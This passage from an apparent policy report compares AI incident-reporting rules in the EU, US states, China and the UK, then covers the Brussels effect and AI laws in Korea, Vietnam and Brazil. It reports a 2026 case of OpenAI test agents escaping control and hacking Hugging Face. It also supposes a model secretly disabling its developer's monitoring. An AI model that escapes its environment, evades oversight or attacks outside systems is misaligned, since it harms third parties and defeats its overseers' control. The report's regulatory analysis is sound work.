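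New York's shorter deadline would not have made the breach reportable, because the state uses the same definition of a critical safety incident as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* shows that New York's reports also cover the same four items, including whether the incident involved internal use. For a reportable incident, New York would get the same limited information as California, but sooner.

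New York has an advantage in that the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will administer the law and can write detailed rules. Both the office and the state attorney general can enforce parts of the law against large developers, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*. The office could use its rules to clarify what counts as deception, but it could hardly drop a condition the legislature put in the law.

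Illinois has enacted a similar law, SB 315, which the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups with the other two. SB 315 copies the four categories, so Arnold and Llerena's doubts apply there as well. It also requires independent audits, which could reveal weak controls even when no single incident has to be reported. Arnold and Llerena criticise limits on how far some states can share what they learn about internal use. A warning to an Illinois agency is much less useful if the agency can't pass it on to federal security officials.

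### China

China was early to require incident reports for generative AI. Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (July 2025) found that only China and the EU had adopted such requirements for general-purpose systems.

China's duty mainly concerns illegal content. Under Article 14 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, a provider that discovers such content must stop generating it, remove it, retrain or adjust the model, and report to the authorities. It must also report anyone who uses the service for illegal activities. The nonprofit Future of Life Institute notes that the article creates a channel for reporting to the government but isn't directly tied to catastrophic or frontier-safety events.

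If a Chinese lab's agents escaped from a test and hacked a competitor, Article 14 would probably not apply, because the agents produced no illegal content and no user misused a service. Article 2 also excludes organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. This exclusion is similar to the EU's research exemption.

The hacked company might have to report the attack under China's cybersecurity rules. Since November 2025, network operators have had four hours to report an incident graded "relatively major" or worse, or one hour if they run critical infrastructure. The grade depends on the damage, such as the number of people whose data leaked. Chinese authorities could therefore learn of a serious attack much sooner than the AI Office would. But the report would come from the victim, who might not know that an AI model was responsible.

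### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. Its AI Security Institute studies frontier models but has no legal power to make a developer report an incident.

UK data protection law requires a company to report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The hacked company would probably have to report the incident if the agents copied customers' names and email addresses, but it would not have to if they copied only test questions.

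The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access a crime, but only if the person responsible knows that it is unauthorised. The separate offence of recklessly impairing a computer also requires that knowledge. A prosecutor would therefore need evidence that someone at the developer knew the agents were attacking an outside company, not just that the testing was careless.

### How American authorities responded

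The main US computer-crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, has a similar limit because it covers people who *intentionally* access a computer without authorisation, and OpenAI meant its agents to hack targets inside a test environment, not Hugging Face's servers. Data-breach laws also leave a gap. California, for instance, requires a hacked business to notify residents whose unencrypted personal information was taken, but does not require the attacker's developer to explain what went wrong.

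California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued the company on 16 November. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53.

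The unfair competition claim relies partly on Bonta's allegation that OpenAI assured the public it was testing models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The nuisance claim is that unsafe testing endangers anyone with an internet-connected computer. Neither claim depends on the four categories in SB 53 or on whether OpenAI had released the models.

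Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the conduct. An OpenAI spokesperson told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The spokesperson said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

The suit has already produced information that no incident report had made public. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. These are one side's claims in a lawsuit, and the 80 incidents may range from trivial to serious. Bonta accuses OpenAI of refusing to give details about all of them.

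The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. A spokesperson confirmed in October that the agency had subpoenaed the companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency wants documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards. It can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so its case, like California's, could depend on what the companies promised.

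These laws are flexible but work slowly. California sued almost four months after OpenAI disclosed the breach. Under a reporting law with a clear trigger, officials could have had a full account of the incident by then.

### Where the EU rule is broader and where it is narrower

The EU requires companies to report much smaller harms than California does. Suppose criminals use a released model to hack a hospital and one patient dies. In the EU, the provider must report the death. In California, it would probably not have to, because one death is far below the threshold for catastrophic harm and the developer has not lost control of the model. The EU rules also cover breaches of fundamental rights and set no billion-dollar minimum for property damage. They require more detailed reports, and the fines can be hundreds of times higher for the largest companies.

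California's reporting rules go further than the EU's for models that have not been released. Suppose an unreleased model secretly switches off its developer's monitoring for a weekend but damages nothing. California requires a report if the model is above the compute threshold and the incident demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. The EU probably does not require one, because of its research exclusion.

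California's rule is also slightly broader for injuries caused by a loss of control. It covers any bodily injury, while the EU's covers only serious harm to health. This could matter if an escaped model controlled a robot or a vehicle.

Neither the EU's rules nor California's clearly cover the kind of breach Hugging Face suffered, in which an AI agent hacks a real company without causing proven, serious harm. The EU's rules focus mainly on how bad the consequences were, and California's category for harmless incidents depends on whether the model was deceptive.

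### What other industries' reporting systems suggest

Wei and Heim studied reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, healthcare and pesticides, and identified seven design choices. The table uses these to compare the EU's rules, California's rules and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), to which pilots and other aviation workers voluntarily report hazards.

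| Design choice | EU rule for models | California's SB 53 | ASRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Mostly accountability | Accountability and learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Providers to the AI Office | Developers and the public to an emergency agency | Aviation workers to NASA |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights and some security | Safety and some security | Safety |
| Level of harm | Actual harm | Actual harm, or deception that raises catastrophic risk | Mostly hazards and near misses |
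| Compulsory? | Yes | Yes, for developers | No |
| Reporter's identity | Known to the AI Office | Known to the state; reports are exempt from public-records requests | NASA removes it |
| What happens next | Questions, tests and possible fines | Review and an annual anonymised summary; possible penalties for not reporting | Safety warnings; normally no penalty based on the report |

Few incident reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, according to Wei and Heim, because companies and workers say less when a report can lead to a fine. US aviation dealt with this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, collect the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million since 1975, but a version for railways attracted only 23 of about 800 companies. AI developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical information, so a purely voluntary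 system might fare no better.

Laws are also often unclear about what triggers the duty to report. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach-notification laws, and companies kept quiet even when the thieves had also taken the encryption key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. The EU's research exclusion could have a similar effect if developers treat every escape as part of an exempt test.

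### A trigger based on loss of control or near misses

Arnold and Llerena argue that either loss of control or deception should be enough to require a report. They would also require reports of events without either if those events are unexpected, reveal advanced abilities in fields such as hacking, or expose failures in a company's safety or security. They reason that the law can require reports for a broad range of events when each report takes little effort.

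In 2026, a loss-of-control trigger could have alerted a regulator to OpenAI's warning sign from late May, an agent's unauthorised use of the internet, more than a month before the breach. The regulator could also have warned other developers. This might not have prevented the attack, since OpenAI itself continued testing.

The term "loss of control" needs a factual definition, or developers will argue about it, as with "deception". A workable definition would cover an agent that leaves its assigned environment, gains access its developer had withheld, or disables monitoring. Engineers can check their logs for each of these without deciding what the model intended.

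Such a trigger would produce many more reports. If ten developers each had 80 incidents a year, and an official spent two days on each incident, the reports would take 1,600 working days a year, the work of about seven full-time staff. The EU can afford that, but the staff would need to understand both AI agents and computer security, and most agencies have few people who do.

Near misses would far outnumber harmful incidents. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. By another estimate, there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. If AI followed that upper estimate, a regulator that received ten reports of harm would also receive 3,000 reports of near misses, and could easily overlook the important ones.

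Developers may also look less carefully for incidents, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more of them than one that doesn't, and may look worse as a result. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum standards for risk assessments and the option of anonymous, combined reports. They would also let companies send a brief notice first, so that engineers can deal with the incident before writing a full account.

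The best compromise is to require a short report for every confirmed loss of control, including during tests of unreleased models, and to collect ordinary near misses in a quarterly summary. A company should face a fine for hiding a loss of control, but not merely for reporting a near miss. Technical details of security flaws should stay confidential until the affected companies have fixed them, because a database of successful AI attacks would attract hackers.

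## How do EU rules come to influence companies and laws elsewhere?

A company that sells AI in Paris, San Francisco and Tokyo can make a separate version for each place or one version that meets the strictest rules. If it makes one version and the EU's rules are the strictest, customers in Tokyo also get a product shaped by EU law. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect, and argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU can spread its standards without international institutions or other governments' cooperation.

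EU rules spread beyond the EU in two ways. The influence is *de facto* when companies follow the rules worldwide, even where local law doesn't require it. It is *de jure* when other governments pass EU-style laws, sometimes because local companies that already follow the EU's rules lobby for such laws. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, spread in both ways. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) reports that companies such as Apple and Google adopted the GDPR's standards globally, and that the law inspired others in Brazil and California.

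Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* distinguishes both kinds of influence from the Act's own legal reach. A Texas firm that meets the high-risk requirements for a program it sells to a Dutch employer is obeying the law. The de facto effect begins when the firm sells the same version to an employer in Ohio.

### The five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, lists five conditions, all of which must hold:

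1. **Market size:** the market is too large and wealthy for global companies to give up.
2. **Regulatory capacity:** the authorities have the expertise and powers to enforce the rules.
3. **Strict rules:** legislators are willing to demand more than other countries do.
4. **Targets that cannot move away:** investors can take their money elsewhere, but consumers stay where they are, so companies that want to reach them must follow local rules.
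5. **Products that are costly to split:** one version for the whole world is cheaper or more practical than several.

The fifth condition explains why companies apply some EU rules worldwide and others only in Europe. Companies sometimes keep a single version of a product for technical or legal reasons, or because they want one global brand. Often they do so because separate versions would cost more.

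Suppose an American firm sells a hiring tool to 200 employers in the EU and 800 elsewhere. It already has a version that complies with EU law, and maintaining a second version for the other 800 would cost €250,000 a year. If EU compliance costs €100 a year for each additional customer, extending it to those 800 costs €80,000 a year, so the firm should sell the compliant version everywhere. If it costs €500 per customer, the total is €400,000, and the firm should maintain two versions.

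*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) examines whether a rule creates mostly one-off costs or costs that grow with each customer. It cites an estimate of €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, plus about €71,000 a year. A company that has paid for such a system can use it everywhere at little extra cost. But human oversight may need more staff as the number of customers grows.

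Whether a company makes a separate version of its product for the EU may also depend on how early in development the two versions would have to diverge. A company can show only European users a notice that a chatbot is an AI. Tesla could restrict Autopilot in Europe with a software update and leave its cars elsewhere unchanged. But a company that has to collect new training data may end up building a second system.

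### A hiring tool and a frontier model

**Market size.** Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU accounts for between 5% and 20% of worldwide AI spending. Frontier developers have good reason to want revenue from the EU, because they spend heavily on each model and can sell it to almost anyone. The EU market matters less to a firm that sells hiring software only to American employers, because it has no European business to lose.

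In 2022 the EU's regulatory capacity looked high. Since then, the technical standards for hiring tools have been late, and the EU has postponed the duties those standards support. The AI Office has stronger powers over frontier models than most regulators elsewhere, but in the cases of OpenAI and Anthropic it has so far only requested information.

The EU's AI Act is stricter than some US rules, but not in every respect. It covers far more aspects of a hiring tool than New York City's bias audits do. For frontier models, the EU requires developers to report much smaller harms than California does, but California's law covers unreleased models more clearly. A developer therefore can't assume that complying with EU law is enough everywhere.

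EU rules are harder to avoid when their targets cannot move away. An EU employer, for example, can't avoid the high-risk rules by having an agency in Morocco rank its applicants. Users of frontier models also stay in the EU, but developers can release a model there late or never. If a developer uses its best model only internally, the EU has no sale to regulate.

Companies are more likely to follow EU rules elsewhere when a product is costly to split into regional versions, but it is uncertain whether hiring tools meet this condition. Changing the training data affects the whole system, which favours a single version. But the Act also requires data suited to the place where the provider intends the system to be used, and a program trained on French supermarkets' hiring decisions may work badly in Texas anyway. International job platforms such as LinkedIn are more likely to keep one version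 because they would otherwise have to run two ranking systems side by side.

Repeating a frontier model's main training run for Europe would be extremely expensive, and the results of a test for bioweapon knowledge are as useful in the US as in Europe. Developers can much more easily vary access, features and user interfaces by country. The EU is therefore likely to have more influence on how developers test models than on which products they offer where.

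### How the 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the Act to produce both forms of the Brussels effect. They wrote before ChatGPT's release and based their forecast on the Commission's draft.

| Forecast in 2022 | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Worldwide compliance is likely for medical devices | Too early to tell; the duties start in August 2028 |
| Unsure about hiring tools, but an effect is likely on international platforms | Too early to tell; the duties start in December 2027 |
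| Little effect on credit scoring and most government uses, because these markets are regional | Too early to tell, for the same reason |
| A possible effect on general-purpose models, for which legislators might add rules | Legislators added the rules; there are some signs of an effect |
| A modest chance that companies will label AI content outside the EU too | Duties began only in August 2026 |
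| Other countries will adopt some EU-inspired rules | Some have, but few have copied the whole approach |
| The US is unlikely to pass stricter rules than the EU | Correct for federal law; California is stricter on some points |

The forecast therefore can't yet be judged on high-risk systems, its main subject. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* argues that few other jurisdictions have copied the Act. *Is there still a Brussels effect for artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the effect as "not as apparent as before", comparing it with the EU's earlier regulation of online shops and social media.

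### What companies have done so far

#### Signs that the rules are spreading

The Thomson Reuters Foundation analysed disclosures from 2,973 companies worldwide. Of those that cited the AI Act, 47% had their headquarters outside the EU (Hajdari, 2026, *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*). The foundation called the effect "not yet broad-based" but visible and significant.

Only 13% of the companies had a formal AI governance framework, and 53% of those, or about 205 companies, cited the Act. About 96 of the 205 were based outside the EU, which is just 3% of the whole sample.

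Many of these foreign companies probably sell AI in the EU and have to comply with the Act there, wherever they are headquartered, although Hajdari's article also describes them as having no legal obligation to follow it. Citing a law in a disclosure is weak evidence that a company has changed the products it sells elsewhere.

Safety frameworks are better evidence that EU rules influence companies elsewhere. Signatories of the Code of Practice must have one, and a developer has little reason to write a separate one for Europe. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives developers a template based mainly on the Code. In November 2025, METR updated it to cover California's SB 53 and added a section on reports about the risks of internal use. A company that adopted the template would follow EU rules worldwide, along with some Californian ones.

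In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its framework, two months after the final Code required signatories to assess it. That timing suggests the Code had some influence, whereas a template alone doesn't prove that any company rewrote its framework because of the Code. But Google presented the change as building on its own research, so the Code may have been only one reason for it, or not a reason at all.

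Companies also influenced the Code. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice* compared a draft of the Code with AI companies' existing documents. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages from at least five companies. A company's framework may therefore resemble the Code because the drafters borrowed from the company.

Even so, the Code can make common practices harder to abandon. A developer that drops a test to save money may now have to explain why to the AI Office. Siegmann and Anderljung also note that Google, Facebook and other large technology companies applied an earlier voluntary EU code, on online hate speech, worldwide.

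*The EU’s real AI leverage* (Christoph, 2026) points out that a lab preparing its first Model Report can write it for Europe alone or in a form that regulators elsewhere could also use, and argues that the EU should make the second option the obvious choice. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) argues that the Code will be valuable for global governance.

#### Products that Europe gets late or not at all

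In June 2026 Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software release. According to *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026), this was the second time Apple had delayed AI features in Europe. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reported that in October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman considered a further delay of about five months the best case.

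Apple blamed the delay to its EU rollout on the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, and not on the AI Act (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). The Digital Markets Act requires Apple to give rival assistants equal access to its devices. Apple said that the Commission's interpretation would expose users' data without essential protections, and that it had rejected Apple's plan to introduce access gradually over 18 months. The Commission replied that Apple had merely asked for an 18-month exemption and that nothing in the law prevented the launch.

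Whoever is right, the case shows that a company can offer a product in the EU on some devices but not others. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple promised EU users the same assistant on Mac computers and Vision Pro headsets, so an EU resident could have Siri AI on a laptop but not on a phone.

Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports on a study that found companies had delayed or blocked 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the US, and that attributed this to data protection rules. The finding again concerns a law other than the AI Act, but it shows that companies can meet strict EU rules by offering less in Europe, without changing their products elsewhere.

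#### Features that only Europe gets

EU rules can also bring Europeans features that other customers lack. In 2024, Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU to comply with the Digital Markets Act. It did not extend the change worldwide, and Japanese users got rival stores only after Japan passed its own law. Apple could easily separate the markets, so other countries had to legislate to get the same result.

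*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, describes how some American firms have responded similarly to EU technology rules, redesigning only their European services. These cases fit the theory, since companies apply EU rules worldwide mainly when keeping separate versions would cost more.

### Could the EU export the wrong protections?

In Bradford's theory, the spread of strict rules raises standards. Almada and Radu object that the AI Act could instead weaken the protection of fundamental rights. As Crum explains, they argue that product-safety law, which the Act uses to protect these rights, is too limited for the task.

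An assessment built around measurable risks can miss some violations of rights. Suppose the Lyon firm's program underrates people who have changed careers, but its overall error rate is acceptable. If 50 supermarket chains use it, one of these applicants could lose 50 chances of a job, and an assessment that looks only at average accuracy would miss this.

The EU took this route partly because the Act rests on its powers over the internal market. Most countries don't have this constraint and could protect rights directly. A government with few AI specialists might still copy the EU's text because it is ready to use. It would then adopt a compromise designed around the EU's legal powers, and its citizens might take a compliance mark as proof that a system respects their rights.

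This danger is greatest where other protections are weak. In the EU, a rejected applicant can also rely on data protection law, anti-discrimination law and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, but a country that copies only the AI Act does not get these protections.

This objection to the Act's worldwide influence is weaker if that influence is small. Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, later argued that the Act would probably have limited reach as a global standard. The Act also has some protections that go beyond product safety, such as the right to an explanation, and a country that wants to borrow from the EU could start with those.

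### Is influence running the other way?

The US government has pushed back against EU technology rules since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That August, Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital taxes or rules, in his view, discriminated against American companies. In December, weeks after the EU fined X, the State Department barred the former EU commissioner Thierry Breton from entering the US. These disputes were mainly about taxes and online platforms, but they made it riskier for the EU to enforce any of its rules against an American technology company.

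Crum links pressure from the US government and the technology industry, along with complaints from European companies and politicians, to the Commission's decision in 2025 to consider pausing the AI Act. The Digital Omnibus then postponed most of the high-risk duties. On this reading, US and industry pressure changed the EU's rules before they could influence US law or industry practice.

The timing makes it plausible that American pressure contributed to the delay, but late standards and unprepared member states were also reasons. Nobody has shown how much the pressure contributed.

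The Omnibus also left the dates for general-purpose models unchanged. Most leading developers of these models outside China are American, so delaying those dates would have been an obvious concession to the US government. The EU instead postponed rules that also affect thousands of European companies.

That reply shows that the EU didn't give way on the rules that matter most to frontier labs. The pressure may still have had an effect, because the Commission can enforce those rules gently. The size of any fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would be better evidence of this than the dates.

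Crum instead explains the EU's influence through what political scientists call experimentalist governance, in which no single regulator sets the world's rules. Governments try different approaches to an uncertain problem, watch one another's results and copy what seems to work. Crum considers this a better description of the AI Act because many of its requirements are procedures whose details regulators can revise.

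Recent American laws support Crum's view. New York took its definition of a reportable incident from California, not the EU. But Anthropic has recommended the EU's compute threshold to American legislators.

### Standards, trade agreements and a treaty

EU rules can also spread through agreements between governments and through technical committees.

Engineers from many countries write AI standards at ISO and the IEC, two global standards bodies. If these bodies adopt methods developed for the AI Act, a company in Brazil may use them without reading the Act. European committees also adopt international standards, so American and Chinese engineers can influence how companies comply in Europe.

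The EU can use trade agreements to ask for compatible rules in return for easier trade. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a testing body in another country can do a notified body's work if that country has an agreement with the EU. A manufacturer there could then have its product certified at home, which would give that country's government a reason to keep its rules close to the EU's. Bradford notes that such agreements are harder to achieve than market influence because other governments have to consent.

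The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, including all 27 in the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which countries outside Europe can also join, opened for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed on the first day.

The convention requires governments to ensure that AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout its lifecycle. It calls for risk assessments and ways to challenge harmful decisions, so it could fill some of the gaps that Almada and Radu identify in product-safety law. But it is much less specific than the AI Act, and each government chooses whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with them by other means. The EU also pushed during the negotiations for a text compatible with the Act, which limited how far the convention could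 offer an alternative.

The convention binds only signatories that have ratified it. It takes effect once five have done so, including at least three members of the Council of Europe.

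## Which countries have adopted parts of the EU approach?

South Korea and Vietnam have general AI laws in force that resemble parts of the EU's AI Act, and Brazil's Senate has approved a similar bill. None of the three copied the whole Act. Canada's version lapsed before Parliament passed it, Colorado repealed its law before it took effect, and Japan decided against penalties. Illinois will go further than the EU in one respect by requiring independent audits of frontier developers, and some members of the US Congress want to go further still.

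A country's rules can resemble the AI Act without being borrowed from it. Canada's federal government began sorting its own automated decision systems into four impact levels in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The EU took its definition of an AI system largely from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and other legislatures may have done the same. A statement by a law's drafters that they drew on the Act is therefore better evidence of borrowing than similar wording.

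| | EU | South Korea | Vietnam | Brazil (Senate text) | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in 2026 | In force; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 | In force since 22 January; fines suspended for at least a year | In force since 1 March | Awaiting a vote in the lower house as of May | Fully in force since September 2025 |
| Tiers | Bans, high-risk uses, disclosure; two levels for models | "High-impact" uses; no bans | High, medium and low risk; some prohibited acts | Excessive (banned), high, medium and low risk | None |
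| Assessment before use | Conformity assessment, mostly by the provider | Company's own review; impact assessment encouraged | Conformity assessment for high-risk systems | Impact assessment for high-risk systems | None |
| Independent checks | Notified bodies for some systems | Voluntary certification | Outside certification for some high-risk systems | No general duty | None |
| Transparency | AI conversations, AI-made content, deepfakes | Advance notice; labels on AI-made content | AI conversations and AI-made content | Notice to people affected; marks on AI-made content | Voluntary guidelines |
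| Frontier models | Extra duties, presumed above 10^25 operations | Safety duties above 10^26 operations | No compute-based tier | Duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk | None |
| Maximum fine | €35 million or 7% of turnover | 30 million won (about €18,000) | Left to government decrees | 50 million reais or 2% of Brazilian turnover | None |

### South Korea

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen divides the law into three tracks: transparency, safety rules for frontier models, and wider duties for AI in sensitive fields.

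#### The "high-impact" class

South Korea classes an AI system as high-impact if it could significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights and is used in a listed field. The fields include energy, drinking water, healthcare, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending, public services, pupil assessment, and biometric analysis in criminal investigations. Much of this overlaps with the EU's Annex III, but the Korean list has no entries for migration, courts or elections.

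Suppose the Lyon firm sells its hiring program to a supermarket chain in Seoul. The firm must check in advance whether the program is high-impact, and it can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer. Since hiring is on the list, the firm must then:

- plan how it will manage risks and protect users
- prepare to explain the program's results and main criteria, as far as technically possible
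- have people oversee the program
- keep documents that show it has done all this.

Under Korea's AI Framework Act, the firm is only expected to make an effort to assess the program's impact on fundamental rights. It does not need a conformity assessment, a certificate or an entry in a public database. According to Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*, the impact assessment was expected under the draft decree to cover who could be affected, which rights are at stake, and the likely social and economic effects. Public bodies are supposed to favour products that have an assessment when they buy AI, so the government encourages assessments through its purchasing, whereas the EU imposes a legal duty.

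The supermarket also has fewer duties under the Korean law. In the EU, it would have to tell applicants about the program. Korean civil-society groups have objected that a hospital or employer that only uses a purchased system counts as a "user" and has almost no duties. If they are right, the Lyon firm must tell the supermarket that the program uses AI, but nobody has to tell the applicants.

#### Labels

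Companies that offer generative AI must tell users in advance and label what it produces. A machine-readable mark can be enough for ordinary content, but deepfakes must be clearly recognisable to people, with some leeway for art. These duties again fall on the company that supplies the service, so a film studio that makes a deepfake with someone else's tool counts as a user and does not have to label it. The EU would require at least a discreet disclosure from the studio.

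#### Safety duties based on compute

South Korea requires companies to identify and reduce the risks of the most powerful AI systems throughout their life, monitor and respond to safety incidents, and send the results to the ministry. The draft rules cover systems that reach 10^26 training operations or are separately designated, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

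That is ten times the EU's figure. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan has disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less computation than that to train. Korea also applies these duties to systems, while the EU applies them to models. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* points out that one system can be both high-performance and high-impact, which gives its operator two sets of duties. In the EU, the two sets often fall on different companies, one that makes the model and one that builds the product.

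#### The grace period

Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) and Chambers and Partners list three breaches for which companies can be fined: failing to give the required advance notice, failing to appoint a Korean representative when a foreign company needs one, and disobeying corrective orders or refusing inspections. A frontier developer that skips its risk assessment is therefore fined only if it also ignores an order to carry one out. The maximum fine is about €18,000, which would not deter OpenAI or Google.

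For now, companies are unlikely to pay even that. The ministry promised a grace period of at least one year, which the US International Trade Administration says covers investigations as well as fines, except in cases of serious harm such as deaths or human-rights violations. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite* quotes the ministry's aim of an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". The ministry has committed only to the one-year minimum, which ends in January 2027, although the article calls the grace period "multi-year".

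The duties in South Korea's AI law apply. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry rejected calls to suspend them. The EU also applied duties to providers of general-purpose models a year before the Commission could fine them, but it postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Korea's choice means companies must start complying sooner than they would under a postponement, and the ministry runs a help desk for them. But if the ministry investigates hardly anyone, it will learn little about who complies.

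#### How much came from the EU?

Eichen, a commentator, writes that Korea followed "in the footsteps" of the EU and Colorado. According to Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, the government's position was that it would consider trends in the United States, the EU and Japan. Korean legislators had introduced their first AI bills in 2020, before the European Commission proposed its rules. Korea's term "high-impact" also appears in Canada's 2022 bill, and its compute threshold matches the one in President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order and, later, California's law. The EU probably influenced Korea's combination of rules for sensitive uses, labelling requirements and duties for frontier models, but several details seem to have come from North America.

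### Vietnam

Vietnam is the clearest case of borrowing from the EU. When its National Assembly passed the country's AI law on 10 December 2025, the state news agency reported that the safeguards for high-risk systems drew on EU and South Korean models, while the measures to promote AI resembled Japan's (VietnamPlus' *NA passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025)). Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026* also describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted" from the EU's Act.

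Vietnam's AI law requires providers to classify their own systems as high, medium or low risk before deployment, according to VietnamPlus' *AI law takes effect, anchors national governance framework*. High-risk systems need a conformity assessment. Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam* notes that AI used solely for defence or security is exempt, as in the EU.

Vietnam made three significant changes. First, the prime minister decides which systems are high-risk by issuing a list, according to the law firm Tilleke & Gibbins. The EU put its list in the Act, although the Commission can add to it. The Vietnamese government can therefore react faster to a new danger, but the Lyon firm couldn't tell from the law alone whether its hiring program was high-risk.

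Second, Vietnam classes a system as medium-risk if users might not realise that they are dealing with an AI or looking at AI-made content. The EU applies disclosure duties to such systems whatever their risk class. Vietnam's three levels fit the popular picture of the AI Act as a pyramid better than the Act itself does.

The third change concerns older systems. Those already operating in March 2026 have 12 to 18 months to comply, depending on the field (LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025)). The last of them must comply by September 2027, three months before the EU's duties for hiring tools begin. Because the EU exempts older systems, an old hiring program could avoid those duties there for years after it has had to comply in Vietnam. Vietnam's law leaves many details to government decrees, so its strictness will depend on them.

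### Brazil

Brazil's Bill 2338/2023 began with a commission of jurists, who studied the EU's proposal and other foreign rules and delivered a draft in 2022. Senators proposed almost 200 amendments before the Senate approved a revised text on 10 December 2024 (Brasil de Fato, *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial*, 2024). The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies in March 2025. A Chamber committee held 12 public hearings between May and September, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

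By late May 2026 the Chamber had still not voted. It also had to consider a companion bill from the government that would create a national system of AI supervisors (Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026)). That part had to come from the government because, under Brazil's constitution, only the president can propose bills that reorganise federal agencies.

Vilela explains that the Senate text has four levels of risk. The top level, "excessive" risk, covers banned systems, including those that predict crimes and those that select and attack targets without human intervention. The EU could not have put the weapons ban in the AI Act, which does not apply to military systems.

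Brazil departed from the EU in other ways:

- **Rights come first.** The bill sets out the rights of people affected by AI before it classifies risks, an order visible in the contents of FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), an industry federation's guide. People affected by high-risk systems could ask for an explanation, contest a decision and request human review. A rejected applicant in the EU gets the explanation from the AI Act but has to look to data protection law for the other two.
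- **Developers would pay for training data.** Copyright holders could demand payment when companies train commercial AI on their work. The EU only requires model providers to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content.
- **Social media feeds are not high-risk.** Senators removed platforms' recommendation algorithms from the high-risk list to win enough votes.

The bill takes its maximum fine, 50 million reais per violation or 2% of a company's turnover in Brazil, from the country's 2018 data protection law. That law followed the GDPR, so the EU also influenced the fines indirectly. The jurists' work and the bill's structure make EU influence hard to dispute, but the bill will not bind companies until the Chamber passes it and the president signs it.

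### Canada's lapsed bill

Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill, would have set requirements for "high-impact" systems. In a 2023 companion document, the government said it had designed the bill's risk-based approach to align with the EU's AI Act, the OECD's principles and an American risk-management framework.

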